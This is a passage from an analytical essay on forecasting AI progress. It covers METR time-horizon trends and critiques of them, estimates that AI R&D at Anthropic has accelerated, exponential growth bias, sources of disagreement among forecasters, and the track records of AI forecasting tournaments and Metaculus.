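These models don't use experts' knowledge of a technology. Meng and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, tested whether that knowledge makes forecasts more accurate. For six energy technologies with existing expert cost forecasts, they made forecasts from Moore's and Wright's laws starting in various past years, then compared both sets with actual costs in 2019.

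The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and their medians were closer. But almost all of the forecasts from both groups underestimated how far costs would fall. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was a change across the whole energy sector, driven by policy, markets and social pressure. Because the six technologies shared this change, they count as far fewer than six independent tests.

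CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* notes that models that extend past trends assume the past rate of change is the best guide to the future rate, and that experts are often the only source of forecasts for a new technology with no data. Even the range a model gives can leave out much of the uncertainty. In *The structure of technological learning*, a study of equipment that makes hydrogen from water, equally reasonable models with the same learning rate gave very different cost projections.

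Experts may do better if researchers ask them about a technology's characteristics instead of asking for a forecast. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a design is and how much each project has to customize it. Researchers then use the record of similar technologies to turn these ratings into a cost forecast. In a check on solar and wind power, the forecast ranges overlapped with 83–100% of the actual costs.

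### Does the exponential come from the scale?

Costs in dollars need no conversion, but METR has to turn successes and failures into hours. The exponential could come from that conversion.

A hypothetical test has tasks that take from one minute to 68 hours, a range of 12 doublings, with the same number of tasks in each doubling. An AI system solves every task up to its time horizon and none longer, so its score rises by 8.3 percentage points each time its horizon doubles. If the horizon doubles every four months, the same results form a straight line when graphed as scores and an exponential curve when graphed as horizons. Both graphs must end after four years, when the score reaches 100% and the test has no tasks long enough to measure further progress.

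METR's tasks are spread roughly this way. *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) found that accuracy on the largest group of tasks was enough to predict the exponential trend in horizons.

Fithian and Drew Nguyen examined the conversion more closely, using results from 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks. METR assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian and Nguyen instead estimated the shape of this relationship from the data. Difficulty rose fairly steadily, apart from the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes mentioned earlier. On tasks held back from the fitting, their models predicted success better than METR's type of curve on all 12 measures they tried. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

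They also estimated each system's ability on a scale that doesn't use hours, as an exam board might rank students who answered questions of different difficulty. After rescaling, these scores matched the logarithms of METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match). METR's exponential growth in hours therefore corresponds to almost linear growth in ability on this scale.

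Measuring progress in hours is no more correct than measuring it in ability, since ability has no natural unit. Hours are easier to interpret, and their logarithm follows the same trend as ability. But the method does not create the steady rise, because the calculation does not use release dates. Fithian and Nguyen explicitly say they do not dispute the growth.

The scale matters more when forecasters extend the trend past the tasks METR has tested, which reached about 30 hours in the older set. If 200-hour tasks turn out to be only slightly harder for AI than 40-hour tasks, the horizon will jump after a small gain in ability. If they are much harder, the horizon will stall while ability keeps rising. A trader who bets on a horizon of several hundred hours is betting partly on which long tasks METR chooses.

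Changing the definition of a time horizon can change even its growth rate. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines the horizon as the longest task at which an AI is still more reliable than the people METR tested. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. People, like AIs, fail more often at longer tasks. If their success rates fall at similar speeds as tasks get longer, a small improvement in AI lengthens this horizon a lot. The horizon becomes infinite once AI is more reliable than people at every task length.

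### Errors in the level and errors in the rate

Other criticisms concern the size of the horizons. Moss estimated that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long, because tasks of the same length vary so much in difficulty. A statistician who works with METR replied that their own similar model gave 80% horizons twice as long as METR's, and suspected that Moss had mistaken errors in METR's estimated human times for real differences in difficulty. METR (2026) acknowledges that its curve has too few parameters to fit the 80% horizon separately, so a model that improves on tasks it rarely solves can end up with a shorter 80% horizon.

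Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed a small, biased sample of people. METR's average human times also leave out people who give up after many hours. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed attempts would make METR's horizons 28–47% longer.

Errors that change every model's measured horizon by the same factor leave the growth rate unchanged. If the horizon doubles every four months, a tenfold error shifts a forecast date by only 13 months.

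Ordinary benchmark scores have a different problem, since they must flatten as they approach 100%. One remedy is to extrapolate the odds of a correct answer, p/(1 − p), which have no upper limit. If a score follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, its odds grow exponentially. Suppose a model scores 19%, as the best one did on FrontierMath when the LEAP panel made its forecasts, and its odds double every four months. Its score would then reach about 65% after a year.

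| Months from start | Score | Gain over previous eight months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19% | |
| 8 | 48% | 29 points |
| 16 | 79% | 31 points |
| 24 | 94% | 15 points |
| 32 | 98% | 5 points |

The gains shrink after month 16 even though the odds keep doubling. A trader who sees a score rise only from 94% to 98% therefore can't conclude that AI progress is slowing.

### Has progress sped up?

The best-informed evidence on the current rate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR employees spent eleven weeks at the company. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic let it use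 its models for free.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate is based partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

| Comparison with the earlier rate | Result |
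|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, main estimate | 1.9 times as fast (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's index, other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR has two possible explanations for the lower figure for all developers. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. As with other ability scores, "twice as fast" means twice as many points a year, and a point at the top of the scale may not represent as much progress as one lower down.

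METR's time horizons provide a rough check. Their reported doubling time was 3.6 months (about 110 days) in November 2026, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 135 in 2025 on the older tasks. The November 2026 growth rate is therefore 1.7 times the 2024 rate and 1.2 times the 2025 rate, both below the main estimate of 1.9 for Anthropic. Because the sets of tasks differ, the comparison supports some acceleration but is weak evidence of its size.

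Growth in the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, has also sped up, from 3.2-fold in 2024 to 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, explains why this might not show a real acceleration. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic became a larger part of it.

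If one company's revenue starts at 10 and triples every year, while another's starts at 1 and grows tenfold every year, their combined revenue goes from 11 to 40, 190 and 1,270. The total grows 3.6, 4.8 and then 6.7 times, even though each company's growth rate stays constant. The total's yearly growth can never exceed tenfold. An index that averages several skills could accelerate in the same way, as its fastest-growing skill comes to dominate the average.

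### A lasting change or a temporary one

How far a forecaster should extend the speed-up depends on its cause. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. If better AI speeds up AI research, each improvement could bring the next one sooner, as in the superexponential curve.

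In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Suppose half of normal progress comes from more computing power and half from better methods. To double total progress while computing power grows as before, progress in methods has to triple, because 0.5 + 1.5 = 2. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labor and experiments matter equally, progress in methods is proportional to the square root of labor, so tripling that progress takes nine times as much labor.

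Cotra's own range is four to nine times. She raises it to roughly ten because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation would imply superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year.

By the same arithmetic, to quadruple the speed of overall progress, methods would have to improve seven times as fast as before, which takes 49 times the labor. AI might supply that much, but going from double to quadruple speed would be much harder than the first doubling.

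The main argument for a temporary speed-up is that companies at first used only a small share of their computing power for reinforcement learning, so they could increase that share quickly. If a company raises it from 1% to 50% of its training budget in two years, computing power for reinforcement learning grows about sevenfold a year, on top of any growth in the whole budget. After that the share can at most double, and computing power for reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the budget. The company keeps its gains, but progress returns to a slower rate. If the time horizon doubled every 3.5 months instead of every seven for two years, it would end up about 11 times as long as it otherwise would have.

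METR's baseline counts against this explanation. It covers March 2024 to October 2025, which already includes the first large increases in reinforcement learning, so a temporary boost should have made the baseline unusually fast. If the boost had then faded, Anthropic's progress should have slowed afterward, but METR found that the pace roughly doubled.

The question is still open, because Anthropic may have expanded reinforcement learning later than its competitors. METR thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. According to Newsroom America, reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. METR measured the speed-up on those tasks.

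Outsiders can't check most of the evidence METR found most informative because, METR reports, Anthropic redacted it to avoid helping other AI developers. Much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it. A trader has good reason to take the estimate of 80% less seriously than the measured speed-up, which comes with a method and an interval.

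The table concerns a contract that pays $1 if METR's record horizon passes 300 hours by the end of 2027. It starts from 40 hours in late November 2026 and assumes that each forecast has a typical error of a factor of two.

| Assumption | Median forecast | Chance of more than 300 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time returns to 7 months | 145 hours | 15% |
| Doubling time stays at 3.6 months | 490 hours | 76% |
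| Each doubling takes 10% less time, starting from 3.6 months | 760 hours | 91% |

If Ana gives these assumptions probabilities of 30%, 50% and 20%, the contract is worth 61 cents to her. Ben finds the reinforcement-learning argument more convincing and gives them 60%, 30% and 10%, so the contract is worth 41 cents to him. By late May 2027, the horizon would be 72 hours under the first assumption and 127 hours under the second. METR's intervals in 2026 were much wider than that gap, so a single new model probably would not settle the disagreement.

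## Why forecasters who see the same data disagree

Ana and Ben price the same contract 20 cents apart because they disagree about which growth rate will last. People often explain such gaps by saying that some people can't picture exponential growth. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) attributes repeated underestimates of AI progress to "exponential blindness". Psychologists and economists call this exponential growth bias and have studied it since the 1970s.

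### Experiments on exponential growth bias

According to Levy and Tasoff's *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, Wagenaar and Sagaria published the first experiment on this bias in 1975. People who continued a growing series behaved as if it grew by a constant factor much smaller than the true one. *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* expresses the result as a formula. If a series multiplies by c at each step, people multiply it by about c^β, with β typically below 0.2. For a series that doubles at each step, a β of 0.2 means people expect growth of about 15% a step. After five steps, they expect the series to be twice its starting value, when it is actually 32 times that value.

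Showing people more of the series didn't help, as the title of that paper states. But Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, found that people made much smaller errors when the numbers decreased, as they would in a table of land per person instead of people per square mile. Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, criticizes a classic experiment from this period as flawed research that scientists cited more and more during the COVID-19 pandemic. Later studies with different tasks also found the bias, so the evidence for it doesn't depend on that one experiment.

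Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, looked for the bias in US household surveys from 1977 and 1983. The surveys asked people how much they would repay in total on a $1,000 purchase in 12 monthly installments, and then what interest rate that implied. Levy and Tasoff report that 98% underestimated the rate. For example, a total of $1,200 implies an annual rate of about 35%, because the borrower owes the full $1,000 only for the first month, but someone might answer 20%. Households with larger errors borrowed more and saved less. The 98% figure probably overstates how common the bias is, because someone who understands compounding can still forget that the debt shrinks every month.

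Levy and Tasoff designed a cleaner test and gave it to 569 members of a panel meant to represent the US population. In one question, an asset starts at $100 and grows by 10% in each of 20 periods, and subjects had to give the fixed sum that would equal its final value. The correct answer is $673. Someone who ignores compounding adds $10 twenty times and says $300. Subjects had a week, could use any tools, and earned 80 cents for each answer within 10% of the correct value.

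Levy and Tasoff describe each person's accuracy by a number α in the formula

perceived growth = (1 + αi)^T + (1 − α) × i × T

where i is the interest rate and T is the number of periods. At α = 1 the person compounds correctly, and at α = 0 the person extends a straight line. A third of the subjects scored 0 and only 4% scored 1. The median was 0.53, which corresponds to an answer of about $375. Older and better-educated people did no better.

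Attempts to correct exponential-growth bias have had mixed results. Levy and Tasoff showed 185 of the subjects a graph of the growing sum, but it made no difference. In a later experiment, reported in *Exponential-growth bias and overconfidence* (2017), they found that people overestimated how well they could answer such questions, even with a spreadsheet.

Forecasters should find exponential growth easier to extend on a logarithmic chart, which turns it into a straight line. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, asked 521 people to extend trends in scatterplots and found that they extended linear ones precisely and with little bias. But forecasters still have to decide whether the line will stay straight.

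### Does the bias explain disagreements about AI?

Levy and Tasoff told their subjects that the growth rate would stay at 10%. AI forecasters have to estimate the future growth rate themselves, and they usually disagree about that estimate. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, note that most real examples of exponential growth eventually reach a limit, so a logistic curve may describe them better in the long run. A low forecast can therefore come from exponential growth bias or from a reasonable belief that growth will slow.

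A forecast alone often can't show whether the forecaster expects slower growth or misjudges how exponential growth compounds. The Manifold traders' median of a little over 20 hours for METR's record at the end of 2026 fits a doubling about every six months. It also fits a completely biased forecaster who knew that the horizon was doubling every four months but added the same 4.8 hours each time instead of doubling the total. Starting from 4.8 hours, that gives 20.4 hours after 13 months.

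Experienced forecasters seem to have understood compounding, judging by the reasons they gave. Greenblatt and Cotra both reasoned from the pace of exponential trends, and the creator of one Manifold market chose its answer options to match different doubling times.

Forecasts of self-driving taxis also look exponential. Autonomous vehicles provided 0.27% of US ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024. Murphy and colleagues asked the LEAP panel to forecast the share in 2030.

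| Group | Median forecast for 2030 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 20% | 12 months |
| Public | 12% | 13 months |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 15 months |

Adding 0.27 percentage points a year would give less than 2%, so none of the groups was extending a straight line. The experts' median is two and a half times the superforecasters', but a difference of about three months in the doubling time would produce that gap over six years.

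The bias may matter more in some of the public's forecasts. The median member of the public expected AI-discovered drugs to earn 2.5% of sales from recently approved drugs in 2027 and 15% in 2040, while experts expected 1.6% and 25%. The public's forecast was higher for 2027 and lower for 2040, as it would be if people treated growth as too close to linear. The public may also know less about drug development.

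Forecasters who plot logarithms can make a similar mistake if they extend a superexponential curve in a straight line, which gives a forecast that is too low. Equal distances on the chart also don't always mean equal progress, because of the flat stretch that Fithian and Nguyen found between 2 and 30 minutes. Two people who understand exponential growth can therefore draw different conclusions from the same chart.

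### What forecasters write about their reasons

Murphy and colleagues analyzed 1.7 million words of explanations from LEAP's first three surveys, more than 460,000 of them by experts. They also measured how much of the variation in forecasts came from disagreement between people and how much from each person's own uncertainty. The calculation adds two parts:

total variance = average variance within each person's forecast + variance between people's average forecasts

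Suppose half of a panel expects a benchmark score of 50% and the other half expects 70%, and each person's own forecast has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The variance between the panelists' expected scores and the variance within each person's forecast are then both 100, so disagreement and individual uncertainty contribute equally to the variance of the panel's combined forecast.

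Disagreement between experts accounted for 51% of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other 49%. If the experts resolved all their disagreements but stayed as unsure as before, about half of the variation would remain. Among the public, individual uncertainty accounted for only 37%.

A single forecaster can be very uncertain about when superintelligence will arrive. In the forum post *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, one forecaster puts the median date less than ten years away after talking to some colleagues and decades away after talking to others.

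Profession explains little of the disagreement. Murphy and colleagues made 408 comparisons among computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. Only 32 showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20.

Experts sometimes drew opposite conclusions from the idea that benchmark scores tend to follow an S-curve. When the best FrontierMath score was 19%, one expert expected gains to speed up as scores approached 50%. Experts with low forecasts often wrote that progress was already approaching the flat end of the curve. But a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% is steepest at 50%, so the low forecasts require a lower ceiling. Many of these experts had a reason to expect one, because they doubted that using more computing power on each answer could overcome the limits of current AI designs.

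Other forecasters relied on different authorities. On the Millennium Prize problems, experts with high forecasts most often cited a claim by Google DeepMind's chief executive that the company was close to solving one. An expert with a low forecast quoted the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, who said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about them. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof 15 months later, so the optimists were right that AI was close to solving one of the problems, though the proof came from a different company than the one they had cited.

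People can also agree on a forecast for opposite reasons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that some panelists in LEAP's fourth survey attributed high company valuations and rapid data center construction to a bubble, while others thought AI agents would greatly increase companies' revenue without more staff. If AI companies' share prices fell sharply, the first group might feel confirmed while the second revised its forecasts.

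### Asking what would change a forecast

Conditional forecasts are a more direct way to find the source of a disagreement. In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters whether AI progress would triple in speed before 2029, then asked how their answers would change if AI first reached certain milestones.

Tripling meant that "effective compute" would grow as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. This measure counts better algorithms as extra computing power, so a model trained with twice the computing power and algorithms twice as efficient has four times the effective compute.

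| Question | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| Will progress triple in speed? | 20% | 8% |
| Will it do so if AI beats human researchers at month-long, open-ended projects? | 20.5% | 18% |
| Will each of four extreme events happen? | Over 18% | Under 0.5% |

METR concluded that seeing whether AI could do month-long projects would resolve most of the disagreement about a tripling. But almost all of the change in forecasts came from the superforecasters. The experts may have already expected AI to manage such projects, or thought that other obstacles mattered more. Success on RE-Bench, a set of day-long research tasks, would have changed either group's forecasts little, because many in both groups already expected it.

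The extreme events included a doubling or halving of the world's energy consumption within a year. Both groups considered these events more likely if AI progress sped up threefold or even tenfold, but the gap between their forecasts remained, partly because they were imagining different futures. In their written reasons, experts generally assumed that a threefold speed-up implied AGI, while superforecasters were divided on that and doubted that AGI would change energy use so quickly.

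With only 18 participants, a few different answers could have changed these medians. But the remaining gap fits an earlier result that Sarma and colleagues report from the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where superforecasters and specialists still disagreed substantially about AI risks after months of structured debate.

### Which curve fits

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (February 2026) challenged METR's exponential trend in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* They fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of 15 record-setting models and found that its inflection point, where growth begins to slow, was 6 June 2025. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at that point. GPT-5 came out two months later with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so a curve that passes close to it must level off below about 4.6 hours.

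Ge and colleagues' best argument for their logistic curve was that it fit the data better, with an average squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. But they measured these errors in task length, not its logarithm, so the longest horizons dominate the result. Missing a 160-minute horizon by 20 minutes adds 100 times as much squared error as missing a 4-minute horizon by 2 minutes, though the second mistake is proportionally larger. METR fits the logarithm of task length, which gives equal proportional errors equal weight. Ge and colleagues also chose their curve to minimize the same error they used to compare the two curves, and they acknowledge that the curves aren't directly comparable.

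The fitted ceiling was already out of date. METR had measured Claude Opus 4.5 at 4.8 hours, and Opus 4.6 soon reached about 12 hours. The Foundation for American Innovation says that new models from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the paper on the day it appeared. Those models did refute that particular curve, but growth could still level off later. Ge and colleagues had also said they were trying to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a precise forecast.

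Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* calls "all exponentials eventually become sigmoids" (S-curves) an annoying talking point, though technically true. The slogan gives no date for the slowdown, so an S-curve forecast needs to add a date or a ceiling to be useful. A measured time horizon well above that ceiling would then count against the forecast. Similarly, a year without a doubling would be strong evidence against a four-month doubling time, provided METR still had enough hard tasks to measure one.

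### Whether the causes will last

A good fit to past data doesn't explain why a trend should continue. The forum post *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* gives the example of an accelerating car. If its speed kept rising at the same rate, it would eventually exceed the speed of light, but nobody expects this because people know how cars work.

Ge and colleagues offer a similar argument about AI. They model a system's ability as the product of its basic training and its reasoning (working through a problem in steps before answering). Each part follows its own S-curve. When one levels off, the other can keep overall ability rising, so a series of S-curves can look like one exponential. In their model, the inflection point falls in November 2024 for basic training and June 2026 for reasoning. Further exponential growth would then depend on new breakthroughs, whose timing is uncertain.

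Growth in spending can't continue forever. Sarma and colleagues report that the computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. A $1 billion training budget that tripled every year would reach $81 billion after four years and $2.2 trillion after seven. Experts on the LEAP panel who expected slow progress also pointed to shortages of energy and good training data. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that language models will use up the available high-quality public text between 2026 and 2032.

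The best reply is that the relationship between computing power and performance has held over several orders of magnitude, and nobody has identified a scale at which it must fail. Companies can also generate artificial training data or find more efficient methods. Ge and colleagues themselves accept that breakthroughs have been common over the past decade. If AI is now causing much of the speed-up at Anthropic, as METR tentatively estimates, it may also help find the next breakthroughs.

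The evidence from 2026 favors continued growth so far. METR's reported doubling time was 3.6 months in November, five months after reasoning gains were supposed to start slowing in Ge and colleagues' model. Sarma and colleagues suggest looking for stronger evidence in training runs that cost $10 billion or more. If such models improve on familiar benchmarks but not on new kinds of tasks, more computing power probably isn't enough. If growth in computing power slows sharply and capabilities keep improving at the same pace, the pessimists have put too much weight on money and energy.

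### From benchmark scores to useful work

Forecasters can agree on how AI will score on a benchmark and still disagree about what the score will mean for real work. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* compares two groups who disagree in this way. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, think that a system can beat people at a programming benchmark and still be unable to replace software engineers. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. Eli Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, who helped write the *AI 2027* scenario, agree that there is a gap between benchmark performance and real work but think it is smaller. They consider RE-Bench and some of METR's tasks important evidence of how close AI is to automating real work.

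Narayanan and Kapoor can point to electricity, which took decades to raise productivity measurably because factories and organizations had to change first. Sarma and colleagues also describe a 2025 experiment by METR in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved greatly since, but the experiment is still a reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much AI helps them.

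Lifland's side can reply that a constant gap only delays the effects of AI. The 33-fold gap that Naam found at OpenAI is about five doublings, or 20 months if the horizon doubles every four months. Sarma and colleagues also argue that very capable systems might learn on the job and remove the obstacles to their own adoption.

The disagreement therefore depends heavily on whether the gap is growing. OpenAI's internal horizon was about 16 minutes at 80% success. It will reach a 40-hour week in about two and a half years if it doubles every four months, or in nearly five years if it doubles every eight. Naam's limited data suggest slower growth on real tasks, which favors Narayanan and Kapoor.

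METR's finding that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before supports Lifland's side, because it suggests that AI is useful in real research. But METR measured the improvement partly with benchmarks, so Narayanan and Kapoor could repeat their objection. Their position would be harder to defend if a large company let AI do most of its engineering for a year without losing quality. AI systems that saturated the research benchmarks without speeding up research would be evidence against Lifland, Kokotajlo and Larsen.

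In Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, Ege Erdil gives a median of about 35 years for AI to transform economic growth, and Matthew Barnett gives 10 to 15 years for a less demanding threshold. According to the *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, they disagree mainly about whether agency, roughly the ability to pursue goals independently, is much harder to develop than specialized skills.

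Erdil's best evidence is that an AI system can do advanced mathematics and still fail at jobs that most people find easy. The rapid growth of METR's time horizons counts somewhat against Erdil's view, because long tasks require planning and recovery from mistakes. But METR's tasks are self-contained and have checkable answers. Reliable work over several weeks in an unfamiliar organization, with changing goals and uncooperative colleagues, would be much stronger evidence. Barnett's view would look weaker if AI kept getting better at mathematics and programming but still needed constant supervision in ordinary jobs.

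### Smooth progress or sudden jumps

Paul Christiano expects AI to speed up research slightly, then modestly, and only later dramatically, so that people can see each stage coming. He defines a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over four years before it ever doubles in one. Even doubling in four years would require growth of about 19% a year. Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks one project could pull far ahead of the others. The best argument for this is that AI could automate research inside a laboratory and make years of progress in months, before outsiders see much of the result.

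Their Olympiad forecasts were a small test of these views. A gold medal by 2025 looked like a large leap from the AI of early 2022. Christiano gave it less than an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%. The gold-medal scores in 2025 favored Yudkowsky's forecast, but they don't show that progress was sudden, because it could have been smooth and still faster than Christiano expected.

An AI can also reach a milestone suddenly even when its underlying ability improves steadily. Suppose an AI needs to solve at least five of six problems to win gold, and has the same independent chance of solving each.

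| Chance of solving each problem | Chance of gold |
|---|---|
| 50% | 11% |
| 70% | 42% |
| 90% | 89% |

Sarma and colleagues cite research that found this effect in language models. Some abilities seemed to appear abruptly when researchers counted only fully correct answers, but improved smoothly when they measured the probability the model assigned to the right answer.

A similar problem affects LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of hard programming problems. The median LEAP expert forecast a best score of 14% for 2026, and GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. According to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's post, the set had only 15 problems. The best earlier models had solved only one each, but together they had solved three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, so the record for a single model rose fivefold, while the number of problems solved by at least one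 model rose much less.

Examples like these also expose a weakness in Christiano's view. A commenter quoted on Astral Codex Ten objects that people can always find some measure that looks smooth in hindsight. The commenter adds that gradual progress inside a company can look instantaneous to the public, as it did when an AI beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. A fair test therefore requires both sides to choose the measure in advance.

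METR's time horizon could help settle disagreements about the pace of progress, but its intervals have been too wide to distinguish a jump from the existing trend. If the record doubled every four months, it would have risen from 5.3 hours with Opus 4.5 to about 8 with Opus 4.6. METR's estimate of about 12 looks like a jump, but its interval easily included 8.

Christiano would clearly be wrong if the world economy doubled in one year without first doubling over a four-year period. Yudkowsky's view would look much weaker if AI transformed the economy over many years while several companies remained close competitors.

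Traders who agree on the median can still value contracts differently before the outcome is known, because they disagree about how steady progress will be. Suppose two traders both give 490 hours as their median for METR's record time horizon at the end of 2027. One expects smooth progress, with a typical error of a factor of two, and the other expects jumps and stalls, with a typical error of a factor of five. A contract that pays $1 if the horizon passes 2,000 hours is worth about 2 cents to the first trader and 19 cents to the second. A contract that pays $1 if it stays below 100 hours is worth about 1 cent to the first and 16 cents to the second.

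## What tournaments and panels got right and wrong

Several contests and surveys about AI progress have passed some of their deadlines, so researchers can compare the forecasts with what happened. Most participants stated probabilities or ranges instead of trading contracts, so the results show how accurate considered opinions about AI have been, not exactly how accurate market prices are.

### Results up to 2023

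In 2016, 352 AI researchers estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked their estimates after ChatGPT had surprised much of the press, when AI could write high school essays but still couldn't fold laundry. It concluded that the researchers had judged the overall pace about right.

A contest that began in August 2021 went much worse. Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid for forecasts of the record scores on four benchmarks as of 30 June each year from 2022 to 2025. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind competed for $5,000 per benchmark, spread over the four years.

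| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Problems from mathematics contests | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams, high school and above | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognizing actions in videos | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Recognizing images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

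The MATH and MMLU results were far outside what the forecasters thought likely. Hypermind's website limited how wide a range people could enter on some questions, which may explain part of the miss. But Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 for a forecast without that limit from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record. The group gave AI about a one-in-four chance of scoring above 50% on MATH in 2026, but AI reached 50% in 2022.

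The record on the MATH benchmark was about 7% until 30 June 2022, the day the forecasts came due, when a new model scored 50.3%. If its developers had published a day later, the forecasts would have been about 6 points too high instead of 38 points too low.

Steinhardt then made his own forecasts for June 2023 and did much better. MATH reached 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and MMLU came in at the 66th. Metaculus forecasters did about as well, but Hypermind forecasters missed MMLU badly again, even though they had a month longer. Steinhardt had listed specific ways models could improve, such as greater size and better step-by-step reasoning, and estimated how many points each would add. That method may have helped, but two benchmarks are too few to show whether it did.

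In the same period, forecasters overestimated other kinds of progress. Open Philanthropy (2023), a grantmaker, reviewed an AI tournament it had commissioned from Metaculus in 2019. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers. For each of these, the review found where the true answer fell in the forecasters' range. If forecasts are unbiased, the answers should be spread evenly across the range.

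Across 69 questions, forecasters underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic measures such as the market value of technology companies, though that could easily be chance.

The overestimates may not be good evidence about AI. One of the computing measures was the TOP500 list of supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. The number of new papers over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on how fast a field is growing. Still, forecasters who were too optimistic were often far too optimistic. The true value fell below the 10th percentile of their forecasts more often than it fell between the 10th and 50th percentiles. If the forecasts had been well calibrated, it would have fallen between the 10th and 50th four times as often as below the 10th.

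The tournament's forecasts were also less accurate than usual for Metaculus. Their average log score was 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on the site. Higher scores are better, and a forecast that spreads probability evenly over all the possible answers scores zero. About 70% of the forecasts beat that even spread. That is not necessarily a poor result, since even someone who knew the exact odds for the sum of two dice would beat an even spread only two-thirds of the time, because unlikely totals sometimes come up.

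### Was Metaculus close to guessing?

In March 2023 a critic argued that Metaculus was "near chance" on AI, citing a Brier score of 0.237 for some of its yes/no questions. Metaculus replied with an analysis of every AI question that had resolved.

| Forecast | 64 yes/no questions (Brier score) | 88 numerical questions (CRPS) |
|---|---|---|
| Community prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
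| Forecaster with no information | 0.250 | 0.172 |

The Metaculus Prediction gives more weight to forecasters with good records and then moves the combined forecast further from 50%. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends the Brier score to forecasts of numbers. A forecast of a benchmark score implies a probability that the score will be below 10%, below 11%, and so on, and CRPS averages the Brier scores of these probabilities.

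The community prediction was better than guessing on both question types, reducing the no-information score by 17% on yes/no questions and by 44% on numerical ones.

It is harder to say whether 0.207 is good. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster has an expected score of 0.21 on an event with a 70% chance. Metaculus ran a simulation that assumed the community's probabilities were exactly right, and chance alone produced a score worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. The result is consistent with good calibration on hard questions, but 64 questions aren't enough to rule out moderate errors. The evaluation also wasn't independent, because Metaculus was scoring its own community's forecasts.

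### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

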